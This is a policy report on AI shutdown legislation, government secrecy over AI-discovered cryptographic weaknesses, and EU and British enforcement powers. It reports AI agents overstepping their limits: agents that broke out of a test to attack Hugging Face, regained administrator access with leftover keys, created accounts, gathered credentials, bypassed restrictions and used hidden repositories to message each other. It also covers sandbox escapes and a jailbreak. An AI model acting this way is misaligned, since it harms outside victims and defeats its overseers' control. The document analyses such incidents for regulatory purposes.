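The provider of a large hosted model loads copies of the same weights onto many servers and sends each request to one that is free. The provider can cut off customers by refusing their requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours, but the model can still run for the provider's own staff and agents. Cutting off customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI.

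Stopping inference goes further, requiring engineers to end the model's processes on every server and prevent automated systems from restarting them. Any agent in the middle of a job also stops, possibly leaving a payment or database change half finished.

The weights survive this, so someone with the file could restart the model. OpenAI's response shows how long it can take to find every copy, even for a company that controls all the machines and wants to find them. It began stopping the evaluation on 19 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), which it had overlooked because it received little traffic.

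The bill would require a company to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order, since investigators may need to run the model to find out what went wrong, but this also keeps a dangerous model in existence. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, but the bill sets no security standard for storing preserved weights.

A model can also leave behind accounts, keys and code that still work after it is shut down. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access, so shutting down only the first model would not have stopped them. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

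Copies on other organisations' servers are even harder to shut down. A developer may have no way to reach a model that a customer runs on an isolated network. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off Claude once the model was running on a military system. The bill makes no exception for such systems. If CISA's rules required a remote off switch on military systems, they would create the ability that the Pentagon had cited as a reason to distrust Anthropic. If the rules exempted those systems, a shutdown order might not cover some of the model's most dangerous uses. The developer would have no way to shut down a stolen copy, or one that a model had sent to outside servers.

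Other services may depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort urgent test results would need a replacement or enough staff to do the work by hand. An earlier version is the quickest substitute, but it may share the fault that led to the shutdown, and software built around one model can behave differently with another. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. The bill would require the secretary's orders to be proportionate to the incident, but would not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown.

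Security teams are among the users who would be hurt most by suddenly losing a model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. Having one ready would also help them if the government shut down a model they relied on.

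### Would the bill have applied to the breach?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach and to the trouble over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as responsible. The drafters can't have had the breach in mind, which may explain why the bill fits it so badly.

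The main difficulty is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is useful because companies would stop running hard tests if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But ExploitGym was a structured test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass it, so their attack might not count as an incident.

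The government could reply that the test covered only what happened inside the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" is a separate category that the bill does not limit to controlled environments. The government's reading fits the exclusion better, since Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. A court might still hesitate to impose a shutdown based on such unclear wording.

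According to OpenAI, agents first reached the internet without permission during training runs in May. Training does not clearly count as testing, so the bill, with its exclusion for testing, might have applied to these early, mostly harmless episodes but not to the attack on another company. Congress could avoid this odd result by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

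If the testing exclusion did not apply, the breach would probably count as a loss of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute disputes that description in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), arguing that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". This is true of the agents' original task, but OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group. They had also bypassed restrictions OpenAI had set, and the bill lists unauthorised changes to safety restrictions as an example of loss of control.

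It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reads the bill as limited to systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the research model. But the text can be read more broadly, because the requirement to serve outside customers appears in the definition of the company, while the definition of the technology depends only on the cost of computing power. OpenAI sells other large models, so it could qualify as a company because of those and owe the same duties for a model it doesn't release. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that used its best model only internally and sold nothing else of that size.

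The gap matters because there have been other incidents like the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing another pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. By August, Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models had hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. Lieu cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill within the year, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could all invoke the testing exclusion.

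Even with better definitions, an order would have come late. Homeland Security can act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", and it must address the order to a particular company. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, nobody knew whose model was responsible. By the time OpenAI found out on 20 July, the attack had been over for a week and OpenAI was already shutting the agents down. An order would still have let inspectors check OpenAI's work, and they might have found the overlooked checkpoint sooner. Such an order would be far more useful against a company that refused to act.

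The June jailbreak of Fable 5 meets the bill's criteria even less well. Amazon's researchers asked the model for software flaws and it supplied them. It did not resist shutdown, hide from monitoring or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The bill would therefore have given Homeland Security no power to act. If a criminal misuses a model in a way the developer did not intend, the department might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage before it could act.

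Fable 5 might also have failed the revenue test. The bill counts money earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Anthropic released the model in June 2026. If "such technology" means only the model in question, a new model could not qualify until the year after its release. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models would make more sense, and CISA could settle the point by rule.

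Lieu has confirmed that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models, saying that developers cannot fix copies already downloaded. His statement may be slightly too broad, because a company that hosted an open-weight model and earned $500 million from it would seem to meet every test in the bill. An order could then shut down that company's service, but not other people's copies of the model.

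### Objections to the bill

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off, and when that is justified. Lieu and Moran's bill settles who decides, but the other two objections are fair, given the doubts about unreleased models and structured testing.

Thierer mainly worries about abuse. He considers a government off switch for an information technology extraordinarily dangerous and expects conflicts with the First Amendment. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears about speech. The new bill is much narrower, since it would let the government shut down one company's product rather than a network that everyone uses. But a hostile official could abuse two of its provisions. A loss-of-control scenario requires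 no minimum harm, so an official looking for a pretext could probably find one in the ordinary misbehaviour of a large model. Once there is an incident, an order can also suspend individual accounts that the secretary identifies as risking a violation of the law or the company's terms of service.

The fear has some basis, because a federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The bill does offer more protection than the June export order. It names the possible grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. But the protection would come slowly. A company might wait a week for the secretary's answer while its model stayed off, and the D.C. Circuit would have no deadline to decide. That court also deferred heavily to the Pentagon when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion.

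TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more practical concern, which is how businesses would keep operating if a model they rely on suddenly became unavailable. The sponsors can point to the bill's graduated measures, which would let the government slow a model or disable one function before shutting it down. But the bill doesn't make these measures compulsory, which weakens that answer.

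Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The Hugging Face timeline supports this, since agents that take nearly three actions a minute can do all their damage long before a company's 15-day reporting period ends. Moran's own incident-reporting bill, introduced a month earlier, allows only seven days.

The bill lets the government issue an order only after an incident, though some supporters describe a faster power. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, a credible risk matters only to the measures that CISA may require companies to have ready. Letting the government issue a short-term order on evidence of serious and immediate risk would close this gap, but it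 would also make the abuse that Thierer fears easier.

Companies can act much faster than the government, so requiring them to keep a working off switch may prevent more harm than the power to give orders. OpenAI is building towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. But the bill does not require anyone to watch for those problems. It treats hiding from a monitoring system as an incident, but a company without such a system may never learn that anything happened.

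Thierer warns that the bill would burden American companies but not their Chinese competitors, and that firms would do only the legal minimum. Lieu replies that the bill does not slow model development and compares it to crash testing for cars. The comparison is poor because crash tests take place before a car goes on sale, while the bill requires no test before release. The bill is closer to a power to recall cars. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that reliable brakes let developers move faster and win customers in high-stakes markets. Neither side has estimated the cost. A company that runs its model on its own servers should already have much of the required ability, so the burden would fall mainly where customers or partners hold copies.

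Foreign customers have their own reason for concern, because the bill would write a kill switch into law without requiring officials to consult allies before switching off a model used by hospitals or banks in allied countries. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Reuters reported the day before the bill's introduction that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". Foreign governments may respond to the bill by seeking more control at home, for example through a power over data centres like the one proposed in Britain.

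### Prospects in Congress

By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They would have some advantages there, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

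Lawmakers have not yet agreed on what an AI law should contain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that a kill switch was among the leading ideas, along with safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Broader bills before Congress would also let the government suspend a model, so a shutdown power could pass within one of them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because Trump will still be president and has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

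## Secrecy and limits on publishing dangerous AI research

Shutting down a model does not contain a discovery it has already made. If a model works out a new way to attack a widely used security system, someone can still email, steal or publish the few pages of mathematics that describe it. In 2026 the US government faced this problem with cryptography, the mathematical methods that scramble information so that only someone with the key can read it. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked them to pause the research.

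### The request and the companies' answer

The government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the NSA wanted some of this research to continue at OpenAI and Anthropic only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency.

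On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the affected systems. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged faster upgrades. The NSA wants organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

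In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

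They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. A day later, VandeHei still found it unclear whether every company had paused.

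No subpoena, licence requirement or other legal order appears in these accounts, so the companies were apparently free to refuse. Refusing could still have hurt them, because a company that turned the NSA down in December might need its cooperation to release a model in January. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which new models count as "covered", and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

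### Four powers to keep information secret

If a company had refused, officials could have looked to four existing powers.

| Power | What triggers it | Does it reach privately funded AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government owns, produces or controls information whose disclosure could damage national security | Usually not, unless the company works for the government or uses its secrets |
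| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | A defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security | Yes, if the company applies for a patent |
| "Restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of such material for energy | Yes, but only on those subjects |
| Export control | Controlled technical information goes abroad or to a foreign person | Yes, with broad exemptions for published information |

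Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A company's discovery does not qualify just because the company reported it to the NSA. The NSA can classify its own analysis of the discovery, and a company employee with a security clearance who reads the analysis must then keep it secret. If the NSA hired the company to continue the research, the agency could also classify the results.

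Officials can also tell their own staff not to publish. In June 2026 the White House instructed CAISI to stop publishing assessments of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was evidently brief or incomplete, because CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was public by July.

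The Invention Secrecy Act goes further, since it lets the government impose secrecy on a private inventor who has never taken public money. Under the text in govinfo's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies any application that raises security concerns. If an agency's head concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner must renew it for another year whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. Orders issued during a war or a declared national emergency last until some months after it ends.

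The applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the invention and any claim against the government over it. The full chapter, reproduced in FAS's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, also includes a criminal penalty.

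An AI company that sought a patent on a much cheaper way to train models could receive such an order. But companies often keep their best methods as trade secrets, which leaves the commissioner with no application to inspect. The act is an especially poor fit for the cryptography findings, because US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics.

Restricted data is the broadest of these categories within its subject, nuclear weapons. Such information is "born secret", meaning that the law restricts it from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. If a model produced a workable nuclear bomb design during a safety test at a private company, the design would arguably be restricted data immediately. A method of breaking encryption would not qualify, however much damage it could do, because it does not concern nuclear weapons.

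Export controls cover some technical information about codebreaking. The Commerce Control List includes equipment and software designed to break codes, and the technology needed to develop them, so a detailed finding might already be covered. Explaining it to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export, unless an exemption applied.

One exemption from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers the results of fundamental research, but only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A company that voluntarily kept its results secret at the NSA's request could therefore lose the exemption and make the work subject to the EAR. Published results would normally fall outside the regulations.

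### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is an order that forbids people to publish something, as opposed to a punishment after they publish it. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", so classification alone was not enough.

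Eight years later the government won an order against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine that planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works without access to classified documents. The government argued that the article still contained restricted data, and the Atomic Energy Act allowed it to seek an injunction. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted one in March 1979. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the court reasoned that the First Amendment could not be so absolute that it protected speech capable of ending all future speech.

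The order stayed in effect for about six months, until another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so it binds nobody else. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has directly weighed the "born secret" rule against the First Amendment.

The government would have a harder time stopping OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing an attack on encryption than it had in 1979, when it could rely on a statute written for the subject and everyone knew the weapon's effects. No comparable statute covers cryptography, and the agencies' own finding of no immediate and widespread threat would help the companies in court. Officials could reply that the threat is small because the methods are still secret. That argument would be strong against publishing a complete,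 working attack but weak against publishing a theoretical result that nobody can yet use.

Mark and Scher think Congress could use the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. Congress would have to pass a new law, partly because of the major questions doctrine, and the government would need hard evidence of harm each time it tried to enforce secrecy. They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as the bomb had. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 give the government more evidence to show a judge, but they don't show destructive power close to a hydrogen bomb's.

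### Bernstein and the question of code

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it together with its human-readable source code. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export licence even to post it online. He sued in 1995, complaining that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to present it at conferences.

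The district court decided that source code is speech and the licence requirement was a prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999. By then the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, and the panel objected that its officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or effective court review. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding precedent.

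How far Bernstein's reasoning protects AI research depends on what the government tries to restrict. A scientific paper or a readable training algorithm resembles Snuffle, the encryption program in that case, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it, though perhaps less strongly for a company than for a university. They and the Institute for Law & AI expect less protection for model weights, which Mark and Scher compare to object code. BIS's former control on weights exempted published ones, so it didn't test whether the First Amendment protects publishing them.

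Text that a model writes would probably count as the speech of the person using the model, so a mathematician who publishes a proof found by an AI system should have about the same rights as one who found it alone. The First Amendment objection would be weaker against an order to stop running a model on cryptographic problems, because the order would restrict an activity before anyone had anything to publish. However, none of the four secrecy powers authorises such an order.

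Since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In a 2008 case that Mark and Scher cite, an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand. Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

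They infer that a court would accept limits on releasing a model that could help build biological weapons, but would be more sceptical if the danger was loss of control. This inference seems right for a company dealing directly with a known terrorist group. It is less convincing for public release, because *Holder* concerned help given to particular organisations and left people free to speak independently.

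If Congress wanted officials to review dangerous research before publication, it would probably have to fix the faults the judges found in the encryption rules. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for licensing systems that restrict speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The NSA's informal request included none of these, although a company that rejects one can still legally publish.

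### Secrecy while others make repairs

Temporary secrecy is normal in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after the repair, so that users have the fix before criminals learn the method. The government and the companies withheld details in December for the same reason. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that officials or companies had briefed Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Organisations can install the new standards without knowing how an attack on the old ones works.

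But a software maker may need days to fix a flaw, while replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. American and British officials had set the start of 2031 as their goal. The findings probably can't stay secret that long. Two companies made them independently, which is good evidence that a third could. CAISI estimated that leading Chinese open models were months behind the American frontier. The American companies' unreleased models are stronger than the ones CAISI compared, so their lead may be longer, but a four-year lead would be surprising.

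The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument that week in an essay titled *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement and acted consistently with her view by withholding their methods and defending further testing.

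The best argument for a pause in testing is that every new finding gives spies something more to steal, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A pause would make sense if the NSA thought a laboratory's security was too weak to protect its results. But it would also leave defenders with less information. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and AI models are now among the most capable attackers. If the laboratories stop testing, nobody will learn whether the replacement systems also have weaknesses.

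The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has more than 20 cryptographers, has asked AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. thezvi reprints the request in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Reports of failed attacks are useful to anyone choosing a new cryptographic standard, and most could be published without giving an attacker a working method.

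The group had formed to review a separate set of theoretical results from Anthropic, which posed no practical threat. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Anthropic shared them privately with several cryptographers in November and published them at the end of the month, after days of alarming rumours. Knodel wishes that commentators had waited. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, blamed the weeks of secrecy for "unnecessary panic". Glazer has a point about these results, since Anthropic had already published attacks that affected no system in use, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). But the companies were also holding more serious findings at the time, and outsiders could not tell which findings the rumours were about.

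Somebody also has to decide when the secrecy ends, and the NSA has mixed motives because it can use a weakness to spy. Reuters' *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* recounts the agency's long effort to get hidden access built into commercial products. In one case, the network equipment maker Juniper told members of Congress that a foreign government had taken over a mechanism the NSA had first created. In December the agency warned the public sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but its request to the companies had no published end date. Congress could set one by borrowing the yearly renewal from the Invention Secrecy Act. Appeals would go to a judge who can see the secret evidence instead of the commerce secretary.

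## Enforcement powers in the European Union, Britain and China

A government outside the United States that wants to restrict a frontier model usually has to deal with a foreign company. The European Union uses access to its market as leverage, Britain relies on developers' cooperation, and China reviews AI services before its public can use them. Allied governments also worry about losing models they want to keep, as happened when an American export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

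### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a product-safety law, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows it is developing such a model. The developer must also test the model for weaknesses, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

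The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office's powers "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed" over frontier AI. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's records on a model and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The demand must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

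If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the European Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In the United States, CAISI needs developers' consent for the same access to closed models.

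Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require a developer to comply with the Act's basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, apart from the general rule that every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission order a withdrawal on less evidence than it needs to order a developer to reduce a risk. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

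A developer can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding. By contrast, there is no known penalty if Anthropic breaks the commitments it made to the US government in June.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of its measures, even though the Act calls them "requests". The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with $73 billion in annual revenue could owe about $2.2 billion, equal to 110 days of the largest daily fine in the American AI Kill Switch Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

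### What applies in December 2026, and what the Commission has used

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, so all of these powers apply in December 2026. Developers have longer to make models released before August 2025 comply, but few of today's frontier models are that old. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, eased many of the Act's other rules in July but left these four articles unchanged.

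The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI "systems" whose maker developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The Act treats a system, such as a chatbot, as distinct from the model it is built around. The office's powers over systems include on-site inspections, which the articles on models do not mention. The office may therefore be able to enter a company's premises to inspect its chatbot, even though it has no express right to do so for the underlying model.

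The Commission sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, 27 days after it gained the power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press reports conflated the two, implying that all 30 had to answer questions about safety. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

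The AI incidents of the summer led to more specific questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that on 6 November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Both companies had filed reports, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If the companies did not record what their agents did, the Commission cannot find out by demanding their records.

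KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, 19 weeks after OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine under its new powers.

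This is slow for an emergency, although the attack was over before the powers began and no order could have stopped it. The European Commission also prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient.

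### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The proceedings would raise the same difficulty as the American shutdown bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it did not apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. However, a Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will apply them if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

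The official's reading makes practical sense, because Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not OpenAI was running a test. The Act also gives it some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than for the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market, and in the autumn it was still asking the companies whether they had affected European organisations. A court may well have to decide whether the Act applies.

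### Staff, test sites and politics

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argues that such a small staff should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, and the 30 letters about training data show how easily other duties can take up the office's time.

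The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need them before it can safely use Article 92 on a model that is good at escaping. In July, models attacked real targets during tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more experience than the Commission.

Enforcement may also strain diplomatic relations. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The leading developers are American, so almost any serious use of the AI Act will provoke the same response. Washington has a similar problem with China and reportedly held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies for diplomatic reasons.

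### What the Act leaves to member states

The AI Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, also excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The Act does not apply if the French army uses a chatbot built only for choosing targets, but it probably does if a police force uses the same software to watch a football crowd, because policing is a matter of public security rather than national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that public and national security are hard to tell apart in practice and that other laws may narrow the exclusion.

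A general-purpose model on public sale is not exclusively military, so the exclusion does not stop the Commission from investigating whether it helps people make weapons. But the Commission has no intelligence service. If French intelligence learned that terrorists were using an American model to design a pathogen, France could give the evidence to the Commission and ask for an order against the developer. It could also keep the evidence secret and act under its own security laws, which differ from those of the other 26 members. The Act has no rule on who should lead in an emergency.

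### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding an emergency power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on protecting essential computer networks. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says the power is aimed at catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security.

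The wording contains some safeguards. It limits the "last-resort powers" to emergencies. The government would have to create the powers through regulations before using them, and these could set out who must advise the minister and how an operator could appeal. The minister could also shut down only the AI system. That option is important because cutting off a data centre's electricity could disconnect thousands of unrelated customers, including hospitals and banks.

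The American shutdown bill would put duties on the company that develops and operates the model, whereas Sobel's clause would apply to the data centre where a model runs. The clause could therefore cover an open-weight model with no identifiable developer, as long as it ran in a British data centre. But the minister could not use it against an agent that had copied itself to servers abroad.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). There is no sign that members adopted Sobel's clause, and it is unclear whether they voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes on amendments that day. In one, members voted 255 to 77 against a proposal that the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

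The bill then went to the House of Lords, where members were still proposing changes in late August. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron that would extend the bill to data centres below its size threshold if the communications regulator thought an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. A similar test would be useful for a shutdown power, since a small site can run a dangerous model.

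### The AI Security Institute: expert testing without powers

Britain's main strength is the AI Security Institute, which has tested several of the strongest American models before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, repair a flaw or delay a launch. A foreign government can also interrupt its work, as happened with the June order.

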